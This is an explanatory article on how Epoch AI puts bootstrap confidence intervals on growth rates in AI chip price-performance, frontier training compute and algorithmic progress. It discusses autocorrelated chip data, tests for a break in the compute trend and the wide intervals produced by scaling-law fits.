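# Bootstrapped confidence intervals on AI growth rates at Epoch AI

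## How does resampling put a range on a doubling time?

Epoch AI is a research institute that measures how fast the inputs to artificial intelligence grow. It tracks three trends: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model; price-performance, the computing performance that one dollar of chips buys; and algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, thanks to better algorithms or data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from evaluations spanning 2012 to 2023 that the compute requirement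 halves about every eight months.

A doubling time usually comes with a range; Ho and colleagues give 2 to 22 months. Epoch often gets the range by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the existing data and refitting the trend to each. The chip estimate is the easiest example to follow because Epoch publishes the table behind it, which can be reduced to twelve numbers.

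### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. In symbols, P(t) = P₀e^(bt), where t is time in years and b is the yearly growth rate in natural logarithms. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln P(t) = ln P₀ + bt,

which is a straight line with slope b. So the analyst plots the logarithm of the quantity against time and finds the line that minimises the squared vertical gaps. This is a log-linear fit, and it assumes one constant rate throughout. Two conversions follow:

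- growth factor per year = e^b
- doubling time in years = ln 2 / b, or 0.693 divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor

Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. For chips, growth of 49% a year is a factor of 1.49, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch also reports growth in orders of magnitude per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor. This is 0.7 for training compute and 0.17 for chips.

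Doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope, so a symmetric range for the slope becomes a lopsided range for the doubling time, extending further toward longer times. If the slope is 0.40, raising it by 0.10 shortens the doubling time by about four months, while lowering it by 0.10 lengthens it by about seven.

### The bootstrap, step by step

A fitted line always has some slope. The harder thing to know is how far that slope would have moved if the data had come out a little differently, and nobody can rerun the history of the chip market to find out. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, gets around this by treating the data as a stand-in for the population they came from, as Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, explains. For a trend line the procedure goes like this:

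1. Start with n data points, each a date and a value. Draw n points at random with replacement, so that some points turn up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Fit the line to this new set and store the slope.
3. Do it again, 500 to 1,000 times or more.
4. Sort the stored slopes and read off percentiles. The 5th and 95th bound a 90% interval, the 10th and 90th an 80% interval, the 2.5th and 97.5th a 95% interval.
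5. Convert both ends into growth factors or doubling times.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, considers 1,000 resamples adequate for rough work and recommends 10,000 or more when accuracy matters, because the tails of the distribution vary most from one run to the next. Extra resamples only make the percentiles more stable, so they cannot make up for a small dataset.

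A variant that Horowitz describes keeps the dates fixed. The analyst draws with replacement from the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted line), adds them back to the line and refits. This arguably suits a quarterly series better, since the dates are not random. The basic forms of both methods assume that the draws are independent. Resampling can also be applied to models more complicated than a line, including the scaling laws used to estimate algorithmic progress.

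A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 90% of repeated samples, if the model's assumptions hold. It does not mean there is a 90% chance that the true value lies in this particular interval. What counts as a repeated sample is less obvious for chip sales than for an opinion poll, because nobody drew these quarters at random from a larger set. The interval makes sense if sales follow a steady exponential trend and random disturbances move each quarter off it. A repeated sample is then the same trend with new disturbances.

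A higher confidence level gives a wider range. When the slopes follow a bell curve, the 80%, 90% and 95% intervals extend 1.28, 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors to each side, so for the same estimate the 95% interval is about one and a half times as wide as the 80% interval. This matters when comparing Epoch's publications, because the institute has used different confidence levels in different years.

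### Twelve quarters of AI chips

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI used 24 AI chips with known sales and prices. For each quarter, it divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by inflation-adjusted spending on them. It measured performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so that using shorter numbers would not by itself raise a chip's measured performance. The result is the average performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending.

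The averages are calculated from Epoch's published spending table. A value of 1 stands for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Fitted line | Gap from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0.71 | +29% |
| Q2 2023 | 0.87 | 0.79 | +10% |
| Q3 2023 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −1% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | 0.96 | −7% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | 1.06 | −11% |
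| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 1.17 | −17% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 1.30 | −20% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 1.43 | −10% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 1.58 | +1% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 1.75 | +12% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 1.93 | +17% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 2.14 | +9% |

The fitted slope is 0.40 a year in natural logarithms, which means growth of 49% a year (e^0.40 = 1.49) and a doubling time of 1.7 years (0.693 / 0.40). Both match Epoch's published figures.

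One resample might miss the first and last quarters and contain their neighbours, Q2 2023 and Q3 2025, twice each. The slope then rises to 0.44, which is 55% a year and a doubling time of 1.6 years. Most of that change comes from losing Q1 2023, which holds the slope down because it sits 29% above the line at the far left end, where a point has the most leverage. Another resample might miss Q3 2025 and contain Q1 2023 twice, giving a slope of 0.34, which is 41% a year and a doubling time of 2.0 years. A typical resample changes the data more than either of these, since each of the twelve quarters has about a 35% chance of being left out, and on average about four are missing.

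Epoch's full procedure gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% growth a year, or doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The older textbook formula for the uncertainty of a regression slope gives nearly the same range on the same twelve numbers, 36% to 64%. The formula assumes independent errors, and the bootstrap makes much the same assumption.

Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals are too short in small samples, but for a simple average of twelve points the bootstrap standard error is only about 4% too small. The assumption that the data points are independent is a bigger concern.

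### Neighbouring quarters move together

Gaps from the line tend to have the same sign from one quarter to the next. The first two are positive, the next six are negative, and the four after that are positive. The correlation between one quarter's gap (in logarithms) and the next, known as the lag-one autocorrelation, is about 0.65. This is unsurprising, because chip generations stay on sale for years and the mix that buyers order changes little between quarters.

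A bootstrap that draws quarters one at a time ignores the fact that high quarters tend to follow high quarters. It shuffles highs and lows freely, so they cancel within each resample more than they would in another real run of history. The stored slopes then bunch too closely together, and the interval comes out too narrow. Twelve quarters that resemble their neighbours carry less information than twelve unrelated ones. In the simulations in *An Online Bootstrap for Time Series* (2023), the simple bootstrap and two time-series versions all had roughly the right coverage with independent data, meaning that their intervals caught the true value about as often as they should. With dependent data, the simple bootstrap failed badly, while the other two approached the target coverage as samples grew.

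If each quarter's deviation is 65% of the previous one plus new noise, the standard error of the slope is about twice the textbook value, and the 90% range widens to roughly 20% to 80% a year. This correction is rough because twelve data points give only a very imprecise estimate of the 65%.

The standard remedy is block resampling. The analyst cuts the series into runs of consecutive observations and draws whole runs with replacement, which preserves the dependence between neighbours within each run. For a series with a trend, the analyst would resample blocks of residuals, add them back to the fitted line and refit. Horowitz notes that whether the blocks overlap often makes little practical difference, but that results can be sensitive to block length and that blocks have to get longer as the sample grows. Twelve quarters are very few to divide into blocks. Blocks of six would be long enough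 to hold the negative run but would leave only two blocks, while blocks of three would leave four but split the run they should preserve. Epoch's account of its method mentions bootstrap resampling but not blocks. Using blocks would probably widen the range, but the new range seems unlikely to be very reliable.

Gaps that go positive, negative, positive also appear when a straight line is fitted to data that bend upward. Epoch AI reports that price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which would mean a doubling time of about twelve years. It then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell, Nvidia's next chip generation. Both rates fall outside the 36% to 66% interval and even the stretched range of 20% to 80%. Growth also sped up between calendar years, with chips bought in 2024 averaging 23% better than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 averaging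 91% better than those bought in 2024. The interval therefore describes an average growth rate that the market never held for long.

Whether this is a fault depends on the use. If gains arrive in steps, one per chip generation, then the long-run rate is an average over steps, and what matters for its precision is the number of generations in the data. The window from 2023 to 2025 holds one full changeover, from the H100's generation to Blackwell. No resampling scheme can tell from one changeover how much the next will differ. A longer comparison is some comfort. By Epoch's figures Nvidia's GB300, which first appears in the sales data in 2025, costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of the P100 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years that works out at 49% a year. The closeness of the match is partly luck, with two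 endpoints from a single company, but it is arguably better support for 49% as a long-run average than the bootstrap interval is. Someone forecasting a single year ahead should allow for anything from near-stagnation to a doubling. (Training compute raises its own version of this problem, with disputes over whether and when its growth rate changed.)

### Which chips, and in which number format

Every resample draws from the same set of chips and uses the same performance measure and weights, so the interval cannot reflect uncertainty about those choices. Comparing estimates based on different choices gives some idea of how much they matter.

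| Estimate | Chips | Performance measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| 2022 | 26 GPUs common in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
| 2022 | 57 top GPUs | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |
| 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2026, Nvidia only | Data-centre GPUs | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
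| 2026, Nvidia only | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 2026, current Epoch figure | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Adjusted for bit length | 49% | 1.7 years |

The first three rows come from a 2022 study in which Epoch AI fitted lines to data on graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) released between 2006 and 2021. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 2.24 to 2.72 years for all 470 GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 for those common in machine learning, and 2.54 to 3.52 for the top GPUs, meaning those with the best price-performance in each month. The full set has the narrowest interval because it is the largest sample, but it is somewhat less relevant to AI because it consists mostly of hardware that machine-learning researchers rarely use.

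Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, with a range of 1.6 to 2.91 years from the 5th and 95th percentiles of 1,000 bootstrap samples. The corresponding 2022 range is wider, nearly all because it is a 95% interval and the 2023 range is a 90% interval. Rescaled to 90%, the 2022 range is about 1.6 to 2.9 years.

In 2022 Epoch called a doubling time below two years implausible given its data, but its current figure is 1.7 years. Newer chips explain part of the change, and a different way of measuring explains another part. The 2022 analysis counted each GPU model once. Epoch settled on about 2.5 years because it suspected that the faster trend among machine-learning GPUs partly reflected laboratories choosing better chips, which it did not want to count as hardware progress. The 2026 measure weights chips by spending,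 so a shift of purchases towards better chips counts in full. I would not expect the two measures to agree, since the first tracks what manufacturers offer and the second tracks what buyers get.

Number format also matters, because chips can run arithmetic on shorter numbers much faster, especially in tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. In the 2023 data, 16-bit tensor arithmetic ran on average about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and a trend in 32-bit performance leaves out that speedup. The choice of format can also reverse a ranking of chips. Epoch AI found that AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best 32-bit price-performance, while Nvidia's RTX 4090 was roughly ten times better per dollar on 4-bit integers.

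In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied only NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs, from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit. Including the gains from sparsity, a feature that speeds up calculations in which half the numbers are zero, raises those rates to 50% and 40%. An earlier Epoch estimate was 30% for both formats. They attribute the gap to Epoch's far more varied sample and to its separate analysis of tensor cores and ordinary ones. They instead use the tensor-core figure for every chip that has one.

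Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate their ranges with the delta method instead of a bootstrap. For a doubling time, this method multiplies the standard error of the slope by (ln 2)/b², where b is the slope, and gives a symmetric range. On Epoch's twelve quarters, with the textbook standard error, that range would be about 1.3 to 2.1 years. The bootstrap's range is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so the delta method understates the upper end, where growth is slowest.

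## How fast is training compute growing, and has the trend changed?

Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold per year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6.0 months. Differences within that interval compound over several years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends 5x per year to 2030, which gives roughly 3,000 times more compute than the largest models use today. Five years at 4x would give about 1,000 times, and five years at 6x about 7,800 times.

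The 5x figure describes language models that ranked among the five largest when they came out. Epoch AI's 2025 draft *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fit a log-linear trend to 42 such models and found growth of 4.8x per year (4.1x to 5.6x). The trend explained 91% of the variation in log compute. But the analyst picks the starting year and the definition of "frontier" before resampling. The fullest test of such choices is *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, a May 2024 analysis by Sevilla and Roldán for Epoch AI.

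### Fourteen years of data against two

Sevilla and Roldán began with 333 notable models released since 2010. A model counts as notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, matters historically or has many users. Compute for these models grew 4.1x per year (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x). For only the models released after February 2022, the estimate was 4.4x (1.5x to 11.8x). The estimate barely changed, but the interval became more than nine times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

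The 27 months after February 2022 are too short to estimate the slope precisely, because models scatter widely around the trend. Notable models include both modest academic systems and giant commercial ones, and the prediction errors that Epoch AI reports imply that a typical model lies a factor of about 60 above or below the line. Scatter of that size barely changes the slope over fourteen years, when the trend multiplies compute by more than 600 million, but over the 27 months the trend multiplies it by only 28. A resample that draws a few small models early and a few large ones late will have a far steeper slope than one that does the opposite. The standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the dates, so cutting the window to about a sixth makes the standard error roughly six times larger. Having fewer models explains most of the remaining loss of precision.

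Sevilla and Roldán took the similar growth rates as a sign that the trend had held. The similarity is weak evidence, because an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x also fits growth slowing to 2x or speeding up to 8x. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses 4.5x per year in its argument, cites the wide interval as a reason for caution.

### Testing for a break

To find out whether growth had changed pace, Epoch AI fitted four curves to the same data:

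- a simple exponential, which is one straight line on a logarithmic plot
- a kinked exponential, which is two lines of different slope that meet at a break date
- a discontinuous exponential, which also allows a jump in level at the break
- a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising

A kinked line can always fit at least as closely as a straight one, so a closer fit alone doesn't show that the trend changed. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) therefore penalizes complexity. It equals k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of data points and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. As a rough guide, a gap of 2 corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of the model with the lower BIC, and a gap of 10 to about 150 to 1. Epoch also used cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts, fitting the curve to nine,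 measuring its errors on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had been held out once. It then ran the whole comparison on 1,000 bootstrap resamples, choosing the break date again each time.

For notable models, no alternative clearly fit better than the simple exponential. The kinked curve's BIC was 6.2 points higher (worse), and the interval for its growth rate after the break ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x per year, evidently because some resamples put the break so late that very few models remained to fix the final slope. The kinked curve still had the lower BIC in 42% of resamples, but that share probably overstates its support. Resampling repeats some models, and each repeat is counted as new evidence in the BIC, which favours flexible curves. The distortion is visible for the discontinuous curve, whose BIC on the real data was 9.5 points worse than the simple exponential's,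 a difference outside the bootstrap's 90% range.

The result was much clearer for frontier models, which Epoch defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released. A simple exponential fit gives growth of 5.3x per year since 2010. Its interval is only 4.9x to 5.7x because frontier models scatter far less than notable ones. But both curves with a break had a lower BIC than the simple exponential in every resample. The 5.3x rate and its narrow interval are for an average of faster growth before about 2018 and slower growth after it. Lohn (2023) had already found a slowdown after about 2017 in Epoch's data, using a different definition of the frontier.

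Epoch AI is not confident about why growth slowed. It suggests that developers were catching up with existing hardware until 2018, and that training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP then required large dedicated clusters.

### AlphaGo and the definition of the frontier

Two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have a large effect on the growth rate after the break. They used far more training compute than other models of their time, most of it to simulate games. Points that high in the middle of the series make growth look faster before them and slower after them. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier calculation that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, so tracking only the record-holder would have suggested that growth had nearly stopped.

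| Models | Curve | BIC compared with simple exponential | Recent growth per year (90% interval) | Five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Simple | 0 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 4,200 times |
| Frontier, with the AlphaGo systems | Kinked | −37.9 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 400 times |
| Frontier, with the AlphaGo systems | Discontinuous | −44.2 | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 1,600 times |
| Frontier, without them | Kinked | −20.9 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 1,300 times |
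| Frontier, without them | Discontinuous | −19.2 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | 2,500 times |
| Frontier, 2022 definition | Simple | – | 3.7x (3.4x to 4.0x) | 700 times |

Epoch's preferred estimate is 4.2x a year, from the kinked fit without the AlphaGo systems. The discontinuous fit gives 4.8x, and its BIC is less than two points higher, so the data hardly distinguish between the two. Over five years, the two rates give total growth that differs by a factor of two. With the AlphaGo systems included, Epoch's text says the best fit gives 3.3x a year, but the discontinuous fit has the lower BIC and gives 4.4x.

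The last row uses the definition from 2022, when Epoch counted a model as large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of its time, on a logarithmic scale. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye and then set a threshold that reproduced their selection. In 2024 Epoch switched to the running top ten, reasonably, because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. On the same database, the switch raises the estimate from 3.7x to 5.3x a year, and the two intervals do not overlap. Five years of growth within the 4.9x to 5.7x interval gives 2,800 to 6,000 times more compute. The kinked fit gives 1,300 times and the older definition gives 700 times, both well below that range.

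Growth slowed later for language models. The break for the ten largest at any time came around June 2020, roughly when they caught up with the rest of the frontier, and their training compute then grew 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x). The current headline estimate also starts in 2020 and has a narrower interval, 4x to 6x. The interval is narrower partly because there are more data and partly because the starting year is fixed, so the break no longer has to be estimated in each resample.

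Epoch AI calls the 3.1x to 7.3x range a 90% interval in its main text but an 80% interval in its summary of results. The range for the date of the 2018 slowdown, October 2016 to August 2019, has the same two conflicting labels. If 3.1x to 7.3x is an 80% interval, the 90% interval would be about 2.8x to 8.2x.

### The case for 4x to 5x

Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x per year as a summary of all these fits. One argument for this range is that the estimate varies little with the size of the frontier group, staying between 5.15x and 5.44x for groups from the top 5 to the top 20 models. This addresses the concern that using the top ten is arbitrary, but it is less informative about the growth rate itself. The groups overlap heavily, and all of these figures come from simple exponentials, which fit worse at every group size tested than a curve with a break.

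Extrapolation from GPT-3 is better evidence. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If training compute grew 4x per year from there, the largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. At 5x per year, the figures would be 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵, so both models fall between the 4x and 5x predictions.

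The growth rates in that exercise came partly from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Sevilla and Roldán also estimated growth using only models released before mid-2020. In that data, training compute grew 3.2x per year (2.7x to 3.8x) for notable models and 6.9x per year (5.9x to 8.0x) for frontier models. They considered a projection using 3x to 7x reasonably consistent with what followed, and it was, but only because the range is so wide. Compute grew about 4.3x per year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, a rate that neither interval contains. Even the bottom of the frontier interval would have put the largest model of December 2023 at three times Gemini Ultra's compute. Part of the miss could be chance, since an interval for a slope doesn't measure how far a single model may lie from the line. Still, a forecaster using the frontier interval in 2020 would have projected a pace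 that had probably already ended.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's current summary is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute again grew about 4.3x per year. If the Grok 4 figure were off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the rate would be between 3.4x and 5.3x.

### Errors in the compute figures

Many of the data points are estimates. When a developer reveals the size of a model and its training data, Epoch can count the operations. Otherwise it often estimates them from the hardware and training time. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, which OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Utilisation in large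 runs is typically 30% to 50%, and assuming 50% would raise the estimate by two-thirds.

For some of the largest models, even the hardware is unknown, so Epoch AI infers their training compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute it knows. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 all have estimates of this kind. Several reasoning models, including o1 and o3, have no numerical estimate.

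Epoch grades each record by its 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative record, but a specific estimate can be more precise than its grade suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an Epoch interval for GPT-4 that spans only about a factor of 5. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades took this form in June 2024, a month after the Sevilla and Roldán analysis.

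In the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors in the compute estimates. In each of 1,000 resamples, they multiplied every compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2, the range of disagreement they had found between two estimation methods. The 2024 analysis describes resampling the models but not perturbing their compute figures. Leaving out this step matters little because independent errors already show up as scatter around the line, and adding the 2022 perturbation would widen the frontier interval by only about 3%.

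Errors that many models share are more serious, because they appear in every resample. If Epoch's estimates were accurate in 2020 but drifted steadily upward to twice the true values six years later, measured growth of 5x per year would correspond to true growth of about 4.5x. With a threefold drift, true growth would be about 4.2x, near the bottom of the published interval. Upward drift is plausible because better algorithms let newer models get higher scores from the same compute, so estimates based on scores can overstate the compute used. Epoch tries to limit this by calibrating on relatively efficient models, and it declined to infer a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

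What counts as "training compute" has also become less clear. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to a shift towards post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x per year would have meant more than fifty times as much. Compute still grew 5x per year among the models that used the most, but these were often not the most capable. Epoch expected the leading models to return to the faster trend, at least for a while. It also asked whether a model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that generated its training data.

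### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

A training run's compute is the product of the speed of each chip, the number of chips, the duration and utilisation. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the first three for frontier models released since 2018, and resampled the models 500 times. The set had 63 models before exclusions for missing data.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
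| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

On a logarithmic scale, larger clusters account for about 40% of the growth in the three components, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6x per year, which is below the direct measurement because missing data means each rate comes from a different set of models. Among models with data on all three components, the product grew 4.27x per year, in line with the direct measurement. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1x per year, but only 22 models had figures for it.

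The direct estimate of 4.17x matches the kinked fit's rate after 2018, which suggests the arithmetic is right, though both use much the same models. A straight line suits the trend in chip speed least, because speed, like price-performance, rises in steps. Epoch also tried a stepped curve and found no significant difference in overall growth.

Faster chips and larger clusters together raised the computing power behind a frontier run by about 2.4x per year. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown at a similar rate since 2024, 2.5x per year, down from about 6x in 2023. Training compute has grown faster than computing power per run largely because runs have become longer. Epoch AI later estimated that training time for the top five language models since 2020 grew by 1.4x per year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), a rate that cannot continue for many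 more years.

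## Why are the ranges for algorithmic progress so wide?

Nobody measures algorithmic progress directly, which would require training models of many sizes with the methods of 2015 and again with those of 2023, then comparing the compute each set needed for the same result. Ho and colleagues instead collected the scores of existing models, fitted an equation linking score to model size, training data and date, and calculated a rate from the fitted coefficients. The range around that rate therefore depends on the equation as well as the data. The ranges also differ between their March 2024 preprint and their paper for the NeurIPS conference later that year.

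### From a scaling law to a doubling time

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a language model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. (Perplexity, the score most papers report, is e raised to the power of the loss.) Ho and colleagues took an existing scaling law and added a time term to each part:

L = (A / N^α) e^(−γt) + (B / D^β) e^(−δt)

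N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the amount of training data, and t is the publication date in years. The exponents α and β describe how quickly loss falls as N and D grow, while γ and δ describe how quickly it falls with the date alone.

In this equation a later date has the same effect as a bigger model or more data. One year multiplies "effective" parameters by e^(γ/α) and "effective" data by e^(δ/β), which gives two doubling times:

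- for parameters, T_N = (α/γ) ln 2
- for data, T_D = (β/δ) ln 2

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling time for effective compute is

T = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

The compute needed for a fixed score also halves in this time. The preprint's central estimates are α = 0.068, γ = 0.004, β = 0.040 and δ = 0.036. They give a T_N of 11.8 years, a T_D of 9.2 months and a combined doubling time of 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months across the preprint's resamples.

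The split of progress between parameters and data is much less certain than the total. The 95% interval for γ runs from −0.058 to 0.032 and the one for δ from −0.002 to 0.080, so either could be zero. But resamples with a low γ tend to have a high δ. With the central exponents, pairing the lowest γ with the highest δ gives a doubling time of about 7 months, and the opposite pairing gives about 20. Pairing the two lowest values would mean that algorithms were getting worse. The trade-off between γ and δ probably arises because bigger models usually get more data, which makes it hard to separate better use of parameters from better use of data.

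### Many models from the same papers

The dataset covers about 231 usable language models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, which are standard collections of test text. Most scores come from around 200 papers, and Ho and colleagues tested 25 models themselves.

Models from one paper share methods and authors, so they are not independent, like neighbouring quarters of chip sales. The paper on Meta's OPT models alone contributed 14 models, so the main analysis keeps at most three per paper. As a check, Ho and colleagues also kept all the models, estimated the correlation between those from the same paper (about 0.45) and used a clustered bootstrap, which accounts for the grouping by paper when resampling. This gave an estimate of 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8.

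They call that consistent with the main interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It is consistent in months, but as a growth factor the fast end rises from about 6x to 18x per year. The preprint's intervals also use only 100 resamples, so two or three fits determine each end of a 95% interval.

### One equation or many

Ho and colleagues compared around 90 equations by cross-validation, holding out one model at a time. In the preprint, their preferred equation had an average squared error of 0.0486, against 0.0485 for the best one. They chose it because it has two fewer parameters and gives a single rate for all three benchmarks. Since the two equations fit almost equally well, an interval computed from only one leaves out the uncertainty about which equation to use.

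Pooling captures some of the uncertainty about which equation to use. The analyst bootstraps several equations, combines all the resulting doubling times and takes the percentiles of the combined set.

| Version | Equations | Doubling time in months | Stated level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 95% | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Preprint | Ten best, pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 95% | 2.9x (1.6x to 256x) |
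| NeurIPS | Preferred | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 90% | 3.9x (2.1x to 12x) |
| NeurIPS | All those plotted, pooled | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 95% in the text, 90% in the abstract | 3.0x (1.4x to 130x) |

The lower bounds of the ranges are similar, from 1.4x to 2.1x per year, but the upper bounds run from 6x to 256x. The growth rate is the sum of two ratios, γ/α and δ/β, so when a fit makes α or β very small, a modest yearly improvement in loss translates into an enormous saving in compute. Ho and colleagues say in the NeurIPS version that they are sceptical of the extremely short doubling times and report them for transparency.

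The abstract of that version rounds the pooled interval to "2 to 22 months". Rounding 1.7 months up to 2 cuts the fast end from about 130x to 64x per year. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, gives the result as 3x per year with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x. He says this interval is wider than the original because it uses updated data. The conflict over whether the confidence level is 90% or 95% matters less, since for a bell curve it changes the interval's width by about a fifth.

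The pooled equations differ on whether efficiency improved for parameters, for data or for both, and on whether the exponents vary between benchmarks or over time. They all use the same dataset and the same definition of training data. Ho and colleagues test that definition separately. In their main analysis, D is the size of the dataset. If D instead counts every token (word or word fragment) the model saw, including repeats, the median drops from 8.4 to 3.5 months (1.4 to 20.9), which is equivalent to a rise from 2.7x to 11x per year. Much of that shift probably comes from losing some 90 models with no recorded number of passes through the data. When Ho and colleagues assume one pass for those models, the median is 9.1 months. They consider the result robust, which is fair for the interval but overstates the stability of the central estimate.

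### A doubling time of minus 30 months

More than half of the models in the dataset do not use the transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to the non-transformers alone and, in the preprint, reported a central doubling time of 8.8 months with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months.

A negative doubling time means that the compute requirement is rising, in this case doubling every 30.6 months. As the growth rate falls towards zero, the doubling time grows without limit, and once the rate is negative, the doubling time jumps to a huge negative number. Sorting by doubling time therefore puts slight decline at one end, slight progress at the other and very fast progress in the middle. Read literally, the interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months contains a doubling time of zero, which would be infinitely fast progress.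 It excludes every growth factor between 0.76x and 1.27x per year, including no progress at all, which the fit did not rule out.

Negative growth rates can also distort the median doubling time. If five resamples give yearly growth rates of −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 in natural logarithms, the median rate is 0.5, which corresponds to a doubling time of 17 months. Converting each rate separately gives doubling times of −83, 83, 17, 9 and 6 months, but the median of these doubling times is 9 months.

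Analysts can fix this by sorting the growth rates and reporting an interval for the rate, which passes through zero without a jump. If the whole interval is positive, they can convert both ends to doubling times. Readers can't recover the rate interval from the two published endpoints alone, because it also depends on how many resamples had negative rates and how negative those rates were.

### Compute and the calendar

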